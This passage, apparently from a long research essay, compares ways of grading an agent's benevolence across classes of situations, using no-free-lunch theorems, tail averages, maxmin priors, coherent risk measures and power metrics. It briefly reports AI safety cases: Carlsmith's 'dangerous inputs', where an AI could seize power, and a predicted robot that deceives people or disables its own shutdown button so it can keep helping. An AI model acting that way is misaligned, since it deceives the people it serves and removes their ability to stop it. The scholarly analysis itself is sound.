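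| Helpful button on each press | Stubborn agent | Learner | Contrary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each agent helps with four presses out of eight. Whatever the first press reveals, each button is helpful next in half of the remaining worlds. If the evaluator keeps only the two worlds where the same button helps both times, the learner helps with three presses out of four, the stubborn agent with two and the contrary agent with one. The learner does better in this smaller class because the first press shows which button will help on the second.

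The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this example. The best known, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, concerns algorithms that search for a good option by trying options one at a time. All such algorithms that never try the same option twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When all problems in a class are equally likely, the algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if the class is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values among the options of any problem in the class produces a problem that is also in the class.

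For example, a doctor has four untested drugs, and one of them works. The class of four equally likely worlds, each with a different working drug, is closed under permutation. No order of trying the drugs is better than any other, and each takes 2.5 attempts on average to find the one that works. If the evaluator adds a world where the first two drugs both work, but none where another pair works, the class is no longer closed. The doctor should then start with one of those two drugs.

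Igel and Toussaint also extended the theorem to unequal weights. The tie holds exactly when any two problems that are shuffled versions of each other have the same weight, and randomly chosen weights have zero probability of meeting this condition. Closed classes are also rare. With eight drugs that each either work or don't, there are 256 possible worlds and about $10^{77}$ classes of worlds, of which only 511 are closed.

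But evaluators don't choose classes at random, so rarity alone proves little. Igel and Toussaint give a better argument in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. They consider options that have neighbours, such as drugs with similar chemistry. If neighbours always differ less in value than the best and worst options do, the class can't be closed, because some shuffle would put the best option next to the worst. Classes that obey this kind of rule are common in practice.

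### Hibbard's proof for finite machines

Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for agents that interact with environments. Each environment in the proof is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the reward, the observation and the next state. The agent sees the reward and the observation but not the state. The result holds under three conditions:

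- The number of states lies between a lower and an upper limit.
- All machines with the same number of states have the same weight.
- No machine ever returns to an earlier state, and every machine keeps running for as long as the evaluator counts rewards.

Every agent's total then equals the plain average of the possible rewards:

$$\sum_{f}W(f)\,V_f^{\pi}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}r$$

Here $W(f)$ is the weight of machine $f$, $V_f^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected reward in $f$, averaged over time, and $R$ is the set of possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent gets 0.5. The proof pairs machines.

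1. Choose a state and an action, such as state 7 and the left button, and two possible rewards, such as 0 and 1.
2. Pair each machine that gives 0 for pressing left in state 7 with the machine that gives 1 there and is otherwise identical.
3. The agent can meet state 7 only once, and the two machines behave identically until then. At any given step, its chance of being in state 7 and pressing left is therefore the same in both.
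4. The two machines have the same weight, so this state and action contribute the rewards 0 and 1 equally often. The same holds for every other state, action and pair of rewards, so the expected reward at every step is the plain average.

The agent may act differently in the two machines once it has seen the reward. This doesn't affect the proof, which treats each step separately, but it explains why states must not repeat. If a machine could return to state 7, an agent that remembered its earlier reward there would have an advantage. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows a similar problem in search, where algorithms that revisit options break the closure condition.

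Hibbard argued that the physical universe also never repeats a state, because some irreversible process is always happening somewhere. This doesn't mean that all agents do equally well in our universe. Agents tie across the class because it includes every other machine of the same size with equal weight, so an environment's past behaviour is no evidence of its future behaviour. People can make predictions because new events resemble old ones without repeating them exactly.

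Hibbard counts each machine separately, even though many machines with different hidden states behave identically, so a behaviour that many machines produce gets more weight. Legg and Hutter's measure counts each behaviour once, which made it difficult for Hibbard to extend the result to that measure. Leike and Hutter later used a machine with swapped buttons to produce a tie of this kind for agents with a finite lifetime.

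### When a kind agent and a cruel one tie

The proof carries over to benevolence if people's welfare can vary as freely as rewards. For every machine in the class, there must be equally weighted machines that differ from it only in how much one action in one state benefits people. Then a nurse who feeds hungry patients gets the same average as one who starves them, because the class also includes worlds where food poisons people, and these offset the worlds where it nourishes them.

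If the agents can't observe how people fare, they tie even when states repeat, because each agent behaves the same way in both machines of a pair throughout.

Changing the situation score doesn't help much. Subtracting shortfalls from 1 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agents still tie. An evidence score based on the same equal weights gives every agent full marks, including the cruel one, because no evidence favours one action over another.

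The tie breaks exactly when some history that the agents could meet favours one action over another, meaning that the action does people more good, counting later consequences, on average over the worlds that still fit the history. Such a history contains a recognisable sign of help or harm. Suppose that when people cry out, they are in pain in worlds with 90% of the weight and overjoyed in the rest. In this simple class, an agent that stops whatever makes people cry out averages 0.9, one that carries on averages 0.1, and one that tosses a coin averages 0.5. If the two kinds of world have equal weight, all three tie.

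For the average, the worlds where a sign is right only have to outweigh those where it is wrong, but the minimum requires the sign to be right in every world. If the class includes even one world where cries express joy, the attentive agent's minimum is 0, however small that world's weight.

A policy that responds well to ordinary signs must respond badly to reversed ones. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind. It defines an algorithm's bias towards a target as how much more often the algorithm hits the target than random picking would, and shows that the algorithm's biases towards all targets of the same size sum to zero. A nurse who is good at comforting humans will therefore do worse than chance with beings who scream when they are happy and smile when they are in agony. This counts against the nurse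 only if the class of situations includes such beings.

Montañez and colleagues also answer the objection that practical problems are rarely closed under permutation. They calculate how often an algorithm can do well, and the calculation doesn't require closure. Suppose one drug in a hundred works and a doctor's method has no bias towards it. If all the sets of clues the doctor might receive are equally likely, at most 2% of them can give the doctor at least an even chance of picking the right drug on a typical attempt. To reach those odds, the doctor needs either a favourable bias or unusually helpful clues.

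### Very wide classes

Legg and Hutter regard the breadth of their class as a virtue. They say that any well-defined measure broader than theirs would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any effective calculation. But this breadth causes serious problems when the measure is of benevolence. The unguessable strings reduce every minimum to 0, and a badly chosen prior can rank almost any agent first.

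Simplicity weights prevent a general no-free-lunch tie. According to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), equal weights over all possible functions fall mostly on nearly random ones, while simplicity weights favor functions with some structure. An agent that has often seen crying accompany injury can therefore expect the connection to continue. But simplicity doesn't settle what crying means, because a program in which crying expresses joy may be as short as one in which it expresses pain.

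Limiting the size of the environments makes the class finite and allows equal weights. The largest machines could then outweigh all the others because there are so many more of them. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 4,096 two-state machines and almost three million three-state ones, before the evaluator removes those that repeat a state. Hibbard avoids this problem by giving each size a fixed share of the weight and dividing it equally among the machines of that size. The lower limit on size keeps a few very small environments from dominating the total.

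Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that it is unclear where to set the lower limit on complexity, and that a test without simple environments can't assess agents of low intelligence. Tests of benevolence have the same problems. A small child may comfort a crying friend but be unable to help in a dispute over a will. If the class contains only complicated situations, the child gets no credit for kindness.

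### Environments that respond to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also want to remove environments that can't be used to tell agents apart, such as those that always give the same reward. They call an environment reward-sensitive if, whatever the agent has done so far, it has two ways to continue that lead to different total rewards within a fixed number of steps. The corresponding condition for benevolence is that the agent can always make a difference to someone.

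This removes the hell environment, where everyone suffers whatever the agent does, and environments where one early action permanently determines what happens to everyone. It also removes the environments that Leike and Hutter used to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so their proof no longer applies.

However, the condition allows mistakes that nobody can undo, as long as the agent's actions still matter afterwards. A surgeon who kills a patient can still break the news to the family kindly or brutally, so this situation stays in the class. The class therefore still contains a slightly milder version of the unguessable codes, in which a wrong guess leads to misery that the agent can only ever relieve a little. If the class contains codes of every length and the possible relief can be arbitrarily small, every agent's minimum is still 0.

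Requiring environments to be reward-sensitive excludes the worst outcome from the class. If an agent kills everyone, nothing it does afterwards can help or harm anybody, so no reward-sensitive environment allows this to happen. An evaluator who adopts the condition to make a test more efficient would exclude human extinction from the test without saying so.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that environments should be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random should expect a total reward of 0, with negative rewards allowed. In one example, a robot that always presses the first of three buttons averages 1/2, while robots that always press the second or the third average −1/4, so pressing at random averages 0. This requirement excludes environments where random behaviour loses reward on average, which they call hostile, and ones where it gains reward on average, which they call benevolent.

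Balance is a reasonable requirement for a test of intelligence, where random behaviour is a natural zero. For a test of benevolence, it would exclude an operating theatre, because random cuts do far more harm than good. The evaluator could subtract the random agent's result from everyone else's, but then a surgeon who let the patient bleed to death might get a positive score for doing better than an agent that cuts at random.

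### Worlds without traps

The robot nurse with the dogmatic prior keeps giving aspirin because it believes doing otherwise could lead to a trap, a disaster with no way out. Leike and Hutter note an exception to their results about bad priors in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the current state contains everything relevant to the future and the agent can get from any state to any other. In these processes, an agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes eventually acts optimally, whatever prior it started with.

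The reason is that no mistake has permanent effects in any world in the class, so the nurse can no longer believe in permanent disaster. Trying another drug leads to bad results for a limited period at most, and the benefits of finding a better treatment grow as the nurse looks further ahead. Still, "eventually" may be a long time, and the weighted measure also counts the patients who suffer in the meantime.

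A class of situations that excludes traps also excludes irreversible harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that in an ergodic environment "there is no such thing as real danger". Any death in such an environment would have to be reversible. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe rejected ergodic classes even for testing intelligence, because many real environments offer no second chance and agents that always get one tend to be greedier and less reflective. An agent that learned to be careless in an ergodic class could have a perfect benevolence score there and still be lethal outside it.

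A model can look ergodic and still leave out irreversible harm. A hospital ward may return to the same state every week, with the same number of beds and equally sick patients. If the nurse kills a patient on Monday, a new patient will take the bed, and the nurse can earn as much reward as before. A benevolence score would need a description of the state that includes who has died, and the ward could then never return to its state before the death.

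If the class contains traps, the usual standards of learning become unreliable. Some theorists call an agent asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that every policy meets this standard after falling into a trap. For example, a nurse who had poisoned the whole ward would count as optimal from then on, because no later action could undo the harm.

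Cohen and colleagues proved that the standard can also require recklessness. They consider agents that are sure to approach the best performance still possible from their current situation, in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the actual environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever, any event that one can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. They apply this to the agent's own destruction, but it also means that a nurse with this guarantee would eventually kill a patient unless it lost the ability to do so.

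*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) keeps traps in the class and restricts it differently. It starts from a "Heaven or Hell" problem like Leike and Hutter's choice between α and β, in which the agent has no way to tell on its own which action leads where. The agent can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar states, though less reliably as the states become less similar. Under standard assumptions about learning, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

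Some such restriction is necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the related problem of avoiding catastrophe, and proves that in general a learner must either ask the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a set that would be learnable without the risk of catastrophe. Learning can also be very slow. With $n$ features describing each state, the paper's bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten features, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

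A great advantage of this approach for judging benevolence is that its class includes situations where people can die. It replaces the assumption that every mistake is reversible with the assumptions that good advice is available and that similar cases call for similar treatment. But the guarantee is only relative to the agent's mentor, so an agent with a cruel mentor would learn to be cruel. The class also excludes situations where the agent is alone with a stranger and has nobody to ask.

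### Situations with people in them

Removing empty worlds leaves situations where the agent can affect somebody. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose test environments that include playgrounds the tested agent shares with other agents, as in mazes and games. In their test, the other agents matter because they affect the tested agent's rewards. A test of benevolence would have to measure how the tested agent affects the other agents, and they would need some welfare of their own, which a player's piece in a maze does not have.

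Including people in the situations isn't enough to separate kind agents from cruel ones if human bodies can work in any way. The evaluator also has to hold some facts about people fixed, such as that stabbing injures them. The pairing argument then fails for stabbing.

Deciding which other facts to fix is harder. A thumbs-up is friendly in some places and an insult in others. If the class gives the two kinds of place equal weight, no fixed policy on thumbs-ups is polite on average. An agent that watches people's faces can still do well if their expressions reliably show how they react. Fixing more facts makes the test easier for agents that already know human life, but less informative about how they would treat anyone unfamiliar. Philosophers also ask how wide a range of cases a benevolent character has to cover.

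If the measure is the minimum welfare score, a class limited to ordinary humans is still too wide, because it includes the field hospital without drugs and the antidote in the locked safe.

### Situations where serious harm is a real option

The evaluator could use a much narrower class that includes only situations where the agent could do something terrible. In an essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI could successfully go rogue, for example by seizing power. An input here means the AI's whole situation, including its history, everything it can do, and the text in front of it.

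Carlsmith restricts the class further by requiring safe behaviour only on the dangerous inputs that the AI will in fact meet. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, and he presumably didn't need to consider every computable world to reach that confidence. A universal requirement is reasonable for a class like this because the agent only has to turn down opportunities for flagrant harm, not guess codes or cure the incurable. A single failure could also be irreversible, which is a good reason not to let good behaviour elsewhere make up for it.

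However, the class covers only part of what people mean by benevolence. An agent could refuse every opportunity to seize power and still be callous to everyone it deals with. Carlsmith aims to prevent rogue behaviour and treats getting useful work out of an AI as a separate task. To judge benevolence, an evaluator would need a second class, made up of everyday situations and probably scored by a weighted average.

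Which inputs are dangerous also depends on the agent. Carlsmith notes that a superintelligence that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous for people even to talk to, so the same conversation could be in its class of dangerous situations but not in a weaker system's. Two agents may therefore pass the test on different sets of situations, which makes them hard to compare. Other people's precautions also change the class. A murderer locked in a cell with nobody in reach faces no situations where serious harm is possible, and so passes a test that covers only those situations.

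## Rules between the average and the worst case

Several rules make an agent's worst situations count for more than their weight without letting a single one decide the grade. Most of these rules use weights that sum to 1, so an evaluator whose weights sum to less has to scale them up first.

### Quantiles and tail averages

A quantile rule sets aside the situations where the agent does worst, up to a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight, and grades the agent by its lowest score in the rest. Suppose the evaluator uses the simplicity weights from the four-situation example and sets aside 10%. Situation 4, where agent B fails, has a weight of 12.5%, which is too much to set aside, so B gets 0. C also gets 0, and A gets 0.6. If the evaluator sets aside 20%, B's grade rises from 0 to 1.

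The rule ignores how bad the excluded scores are. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a pharmacist who is rude to one customer in twenty gets the same grade as one who poisons one customer in twenty. The rule can also penalise an agent for having milder failures in more situations. With equal weights and $\alpha$ at 25%, B and C both get a perfect 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and then acts as either B or C scores 0.5 in situations 1 and 4, and 1 in the other two. The evaluator can exclude only one of the two lower scores, so this agent gets 0.5, even though it never scores below 0.5 and B and C each score 0 in one situation.

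A tail average avoids both problems by averaging the worst scores instead of discarding them. The evaluator starts with the worst situation and adds the next worst until their weights add up to $\alpha$, counting the last one only in part if necessary. The tail average is the weighted average of these situations' scores. In finance this is called conditional value at risk. At $\alpha=1$ it equals the weighted measure, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the minimum.

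With simplicity weights and a tail of 25%, B's failure fills half of the tail and perfect scores fill the rest, so B gets 0.5. For any tail size $\alpha$ above 12.5%, B's tail average is $1-0.125/\alpha$. A gets 0.6 at every tail size, so A is ahead of B when $\alpha$ is below 31.25%. With equal weights, B's failure has a weight of 1/4, so A is ahead when $\alpha$ is below 62.5%.

| Weights | Tail | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
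|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal | 75% | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Simplicity | 25% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Simplicity | 50% | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Simplicity | 75% | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Two evaluators who both use the simplicity weights, but with tails of 30% and 35%, will rank A and B differently, and the example gives no reason to prefer either figure. The ranking also depends on how the evaluator counts situations. If situation 4 is counted twice, as a day shift and a night shift, and all five situations have equal weight, A is ahead of B for every tail below 100%.

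Tail averages can break a no-free-lunch tie, but they may favor an agent that acts at random. Suppose food nourishes people in one world and poisons them in another that looks the same and has the same weight. A nurse who always feeds patients and one who always starves them each have an average score of 0.5 and a worst-half average of 0. A nurse who tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and so ranks first by worst-half average.

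The score given to situations where the agent can't affect anyone matters more in a tail average than in a plain average, where any fixed score shifts every agent's total equally. Suppose empty worlds have 90% of the weight. If every agent gets a perfect score of 1 in them, the average over the worst 10% equals the ordinary average over the inhabited worlds. If every agent gets the lowest score, 0, every tail average up to 90% is 0 for every agent. Hopeless worlds cause the same problem for a welfare score, because their low scores fill the tail before any outcomes the agent affected.

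### The worst average over a set of priors

An evaluator who can't choose between several priors could calculate an agent's weighted average under each one and keep the lowest. If the set contains the simplicity weights and the reversed weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, B and C total 0.875 and 0.5 under the first and swap those totals under the second, so both are graded 0.5, while A is graded 0.6. This rule is the same as the weighted measure when the set has only one prior, and the same as the minimum when it has every possible prior, because some prior then puts all the weight on the agent's worst situation.

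Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One motive for such theories is an urn puzzle that goes back to the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of black in the second urn explains this, because if black seems less likely than 1/2, red must seem more likely. Someone who considers every probability of black from 0.4 to 0.6, and judges each bet by the one least favourable to it, will prefer the first urn for either colour.

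In the theory, an act gives a result for every possible state of nature. Here a policy takes the place of an act and a situation takes the place of a state, so for a set $C$ of priors the grade is

$$J(\pi)=\min_{P\in C}\sum_{\mu}P(\mu)\,b(\pi,\mu).$$

Some of the conditions are standard, such as that the ranking is complete and consistent, and that a policy with at least as good a result in every state never ranks lower. Two others do most of the work:

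- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two policies rank equally, a mixture of them ranks at least as high as either.
- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two policies in the same proportion with a third that has the same result in every state doesn't change their order.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences meet the conditions exactly when they follow the formula for some closed, convex set of priors. A convex set includes every blend of the priors in it. Adding the blends doesn't change the grades, because an average under a blend can't be lower than both of the averages it combines. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all policies.

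The example shows why certainty-independence applies only when the third policy is constant. B and C tie at 0.5. Mixing each evenly with A raises both to 0.55, so they still tie. Mixing each evenly with B leaves B at 0.5 but turns C into the agent that tosses a coin between B and C, which scores 0.6875 under both priors.

That agent even scores higher than A, which is rather odd. Once the coin has landed, the agent is either B or C, and the evaluator would grade it 0.5 either way. So an evaluator who prefers the coin-tosser to A before the toss will prefer A afterwards, whatever the coin shows. The higher grade makes sense against an opponent who picks the situation without seeing the coin, but it is harder to defend as a description of how benevolent the agent is.

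#### Coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians arrived at the same formula from another direction. *On Representing Claims for Coherent Risk Measures* (2007) credits Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath with the idea of a coherent risk measure, and with the theorem that every such measure is the highest expected loss over some set of probabilities. Turned round so that high numbers are good, the conditions for a coherent grade are:

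1. If one agent scores at least as high as another in every situation, its grade is at least as high.
2. Adding the same amount to every score adds that amount to the grade.
3. Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the grade by that number.
4. Adding two agents' scores situation by situation gives a grade at least as high as the sum of their grades.

The last two conditions together mean that an even mixture of two agents gets at least the average of their grades. Quantile rules fail this requirement, as the mixture of B and C showed. Tail averages meet all four conditions, so by the theorem each is a worst average over some set of priors. The set contains every prior that gives no situation more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. For a 25% tail, the weight of situation 4 can rise from 1/8 to 1/2, which is why B's grade is 0.5.

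The theorem is about money, but it depends only on the numbers assigned to states. It also applies to benevolence if both the levels and the units of the scores are comparable across situations, since otherwise adding the same amount everywhere has no meaning. The rule must also cover every possible pattern of scores, because if the agents in a narrow class can produce only a few patterns, a rule of a different form might meet the conditions on those patterns.

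The conditions leave the choice of set open. Including the prior from every reference machine avoids having to pick one, but it makes the lowest average equal to the minimum again. This happens because Hibbard's construction can give half of the weight to any chosen situation and almost none to the others together, so after scaling, that situation has nearly all the weight. To get a different result, someone has to say which machines are reasonable.

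A less pessimistic version also counts the highest average. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes such a rule, which gives the lowest average a weight of $\lambda$ and the highest a weight of $1-\lambda$. With the two priors above, B and C each get $0.875-0.375\lambda$, so A comes first only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 0.73. The evaluator now has to choose $\lambda$ as well as the set of priors.

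### Near-optimal conduct in every state

"Probably approximately aligned" sounds like the name of a quantile rule that excuses a small share of situations. The term comes from Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, where it has a different meaning. They imagine an AI system that repeatedly makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. Each of the $N$ members has a utility $u_i(s)$ for each state $s$ of the society, and the members' utilities combine into a power mean:

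$$W_q(s)=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i(s)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

At $q=1$, the power mean $W_q$ is the ordinary average. Lower values of $q$ give more influence to people who are badly off, and as $q \to -\infty$ the power mean approaches the lowest utility. At $q=0$, the geometric mean replaces the formula. A policy's value in a state is the expected total of $W_q$ from then on, with later steps counting for less.

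A policy is probably approximately aligned if, in any given state, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable with probability at least $1-\delta$. The uncertainty comes from random sampling during planning. For each possible action, the planner draws a sample of next states from a model of the society and collects ratings of them from a random sample of people. It then repeats the process from those states, several steps ahead, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. An unlucky sample can lead to a bad choice in any state, but the requirement applies to every state. If states count as situations, this is a universal test on a shortfall score that allows for unlucky samples.

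The universal test was impossible to pass in a rich class because of codes that no agent could guess. Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid the problem by considering a single society whose state the agent can see, and by assuming that the agent has a very accurate model of what its actions do. They prove that a suitable policy exists if, for every state and action, the model's predicted probabilities $\hat p$ and the true ones $p$ satisfy

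$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)<\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,(\Delta\mathcal W)^2}.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. On the right, $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts welfare at each further step, and $\Delta\mathcal W$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible values.

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the evaluator tolerates a shortfall of a tenth of the possible range, the divergence must be below about $10^{-11}$. A model that put the chance of heads for a fair coin at 0.500003 would be too inaccurate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves think it unlikely that such policies could serve as a primary tool for social decisions.

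Their theorem also excludes the case where social welfare is the lowest utility, because a sample of people may miss whoever is worst off. If one person in a population of a million is worst off, a random sample of a thousand people misses that person 99.9% of the time.

An evaluator could use power means to combine scores across situations instead of across people. With equal weights, A is ahead of B when $q$ is below about 0.56, and with simplicity weights, when $q$ is below about 0.26. When $q$ is 0 or below, a single score of 0 reduces the grade to 0, however little weight it has. Power means between the average and the minimum are not coherent, because adding 0.1 to every score doesn't in general add 0.1 to the grade. They also need a meaningful zero point, whereas a worst average over priors doesn't need one.

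Because near-optimal policies are hard to build, Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose a weaker standard, which they call safety. An action is safe if the best possible policy could still achieve an expected future welfare of at least $\omega$ after it. A filter can make an existing AI system safe with high probability by estimating this achievable welfare for each action and blocking actions that fall below $\omega$. If no action passes, the system stops. With a poor model of society, few actions pass, and the system may do almost nothing.

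Safety in this sense protects against traps because it rules out actions that would make a good future unattainable, but it requires nothing more. For example, a government that always kept prosperity possible but never did anything to bring it about would count as safe.

### Adding up the goals people might have

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an objective for AI systems meant to help people whose goals they may not know. The system considers a wide range of goals a person might have and tries to keep as many of them as possible within the person's reach, rather than trying to guess the person's actual goal.

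A goal here is an event, and $V_h(g)$ is the probability that person $h$ would bring about event $g$ if that were the goal, given the person's own limitations and what everyone else does. The person's power, in bits, is

$$W_h=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has three bits of power. Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta$ to be greater than 1, and use 2 in their experiment. They describe this as risk aversion, because it rewards reliability. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 1/2 each, gives 1.

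This kind of risk aversion does not protect the goal that the system serves worst. Suppose the scores of A and B in the four situations were a person's chances of achieving four different goals. The squared chances would add up to 3 for B, or about 1.6 bits, and 1.44 for A, or about 0.5 bits. Without squaring, the sums would be 3 and 2.4, so squaring increases B's lead. The measure would favor B even though B makes one of the goals impossible, and that goal could be the one the person really has.

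The protection comes when the system adds up power across people. With the parameters that Heitzig and Potham favour, the value of a moment is

$$U=-\Big(\sum_h 2^{-W_h}\Big)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is slightly greater than 1, which discourages trading everyone's power now against everyone's power later. If two people have one bit each, the sum in brackets is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's last bit raises that person's term to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however powerful the other person becomes. No gain to one person can therefore make up for taking away another's last choice between two options.

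An evaluator might want the same guarantee across situations, so that no amount of good conduct in one could make up for losing the last bit of decency in another. This guarantee holds only if the situations have equal weights. Suppose an agent scores one bit in both situation 1, with weight 1/2, and situation 4, with weight 1/8. Losing the bit in situation 4 adds 1/16 to the weighted sum, but gaining a second bit in situation 1 subtracts 1/8, which more than compensates.

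Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. The experiment had only one person, so it couldn't test the protection against unequal power.

Their analysis of other cases also predicts some behaviour that few people would call benevolent. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve their goals. It might also disable a button that destroys it so that it could keep helping.

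### Scoring the difference an agent makes

The rules so far don't specify what the scores measure, and with one kind of score, caution about bad results can conflict with benevolence. Greaves and colleagues take benevolence to be a desire for the world to be better. They contrast it with a desire to make a difference oneself, which often, but not always, leads to the same choices. In one of their cases, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child because she wants to be the rescuer, although a better rescuer is about to jump in. Jumping in increases her direct impact but worsens the child's prospects.

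A difference score avoids this mistake by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It still causes problems when the evaluator also dislikes risk. In the main example from Greaves and colleagues, a fair coin determines how things would go without the agent. The table uses their numbers, with a bonus of 1 in the last column. The policy names are only labels.

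| Goodness of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady policy | 20 | 10 |
| Lopsided policy | 10 | 21 |

The steady policy leads to a goodness of 10 or 20 with equal chances, and the lopsided policy to 10 or 21. The lopsided policy stochastically dominates the steady one, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some level, here 21. Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent agent must prefer the dominant policy.

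But the steady policy makes a difference of 10 either way, and the lopsided one makes a difference of 0 or 21. Over the worst half, the steady policy's average difference is 10 and the lopsided one's is 0. The steady policy has the higher tail average of differences for every tail below about 95%. The argument therefore does count against tail averages when the evaluator scores benevolence by the difference an agent makes.

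It does not count against tail averages of welfare. If policies are scored by the resulting state of the world, both average 10 over the worst half of cases, and the lopsided one has the higher average for any larger tail. Greaves and colleagues note that stochastic dominance is compatible with risk aversion, but they leave open whether benevolence requires a particular degree of it, such as risk neutrality. A plain average of differences also avoids the problem, because subtracting what would have happened anyway takes the same amount off every agent's total.

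A shortfall score can go wrong in the same way as a difference score, because it also compares each outcome with a baseline that changes from situation to situation. Suppose a third policy could achieve 30 on heads and 21 on tails. The steady policy then falls short by 10 on heads and 11 on tails, and the lopsided policy by 20 and 0. The steady policy is again ahead when each policy is judged by its worst half.

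The problem can get worse when several agents act at once. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm, say equivalent to losing half a life. A risky project saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed. Judged by the difference each agent makes, the safe project has the better worst half, 1.5 lives compared with 0. Yet two risky projects are certain to save four lives, while two safe ones do only three lives' worth of good.

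Ranking options by their worst average over a set of priors has a similar weakness. Suppose two people each bet on one of Ellsberg's urns, one on black and the other on red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn or 10.5 with the unknown one. If each considers probabilities of winning from 0.4 to 0.6 for the unknown urn, each expects to save 5 lives with the known urn and at worst 4.2 with the unknown one. Both therefore choose the known urn, and exactly one of them wins, saving 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would have saved 10.5 for certain. Greaves and colleagues note, however, that this rule need not violate stochastic dominance if one option counts as dominating another only when it does so under every prior in the set.

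These objections are about an agent's own preferences, whereas an evaluator calculates a tail average from outside. The distinction matters less if people use the grade to choose or train agents, because doing so will favour agents that behave as if they had those preferences. A more important limit is that stochastic dominance treats equally likely situations as interchangeable. That seems right for heads and tails, but if the two situations were a hospital and a prison, and their weights came from program lengths, an evaluator might reasonably care where the agent behaved well.

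### Letting situations vote

All of these rules need scores that are comparable across situations in some respect. Voting only requires judging which agent acts more benevolently in each situation. Alexander developed this idea for intelligence by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. The definition doesn't depend on what counts as doing better, so benevolence can replace reward without any further condition.

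With finitely many voters, Arrow's theorem again implies that one situation is a dictator that decides every comparison. The theorem applies to any consistent rule that meets unanimity (an agent that beats another in every situation ranks higher) and independence (the order of two agents depends only on the votes between those two). Alexander points out that other rules become possible with infinitely many voters, and that these rules correspond to mathematical objects called ultrafilters.

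An ultrafilter is a list of the sets of situations that are large enough to win a vote. It meets four conditions:

1. The empty set is not winning.
2. Adding situations to a winning set gives another winning set.
3. The situations that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
4. For any set, either the set or everything outside it is winning.

The third condition is much stronger than anything in an ordinary election, where two majorities may share only a few voters. It keeps the ranking consistent. If a first agent beats a second in one winning set and the second beats a third in another, then the first beats the third wherever the two sets overlap.

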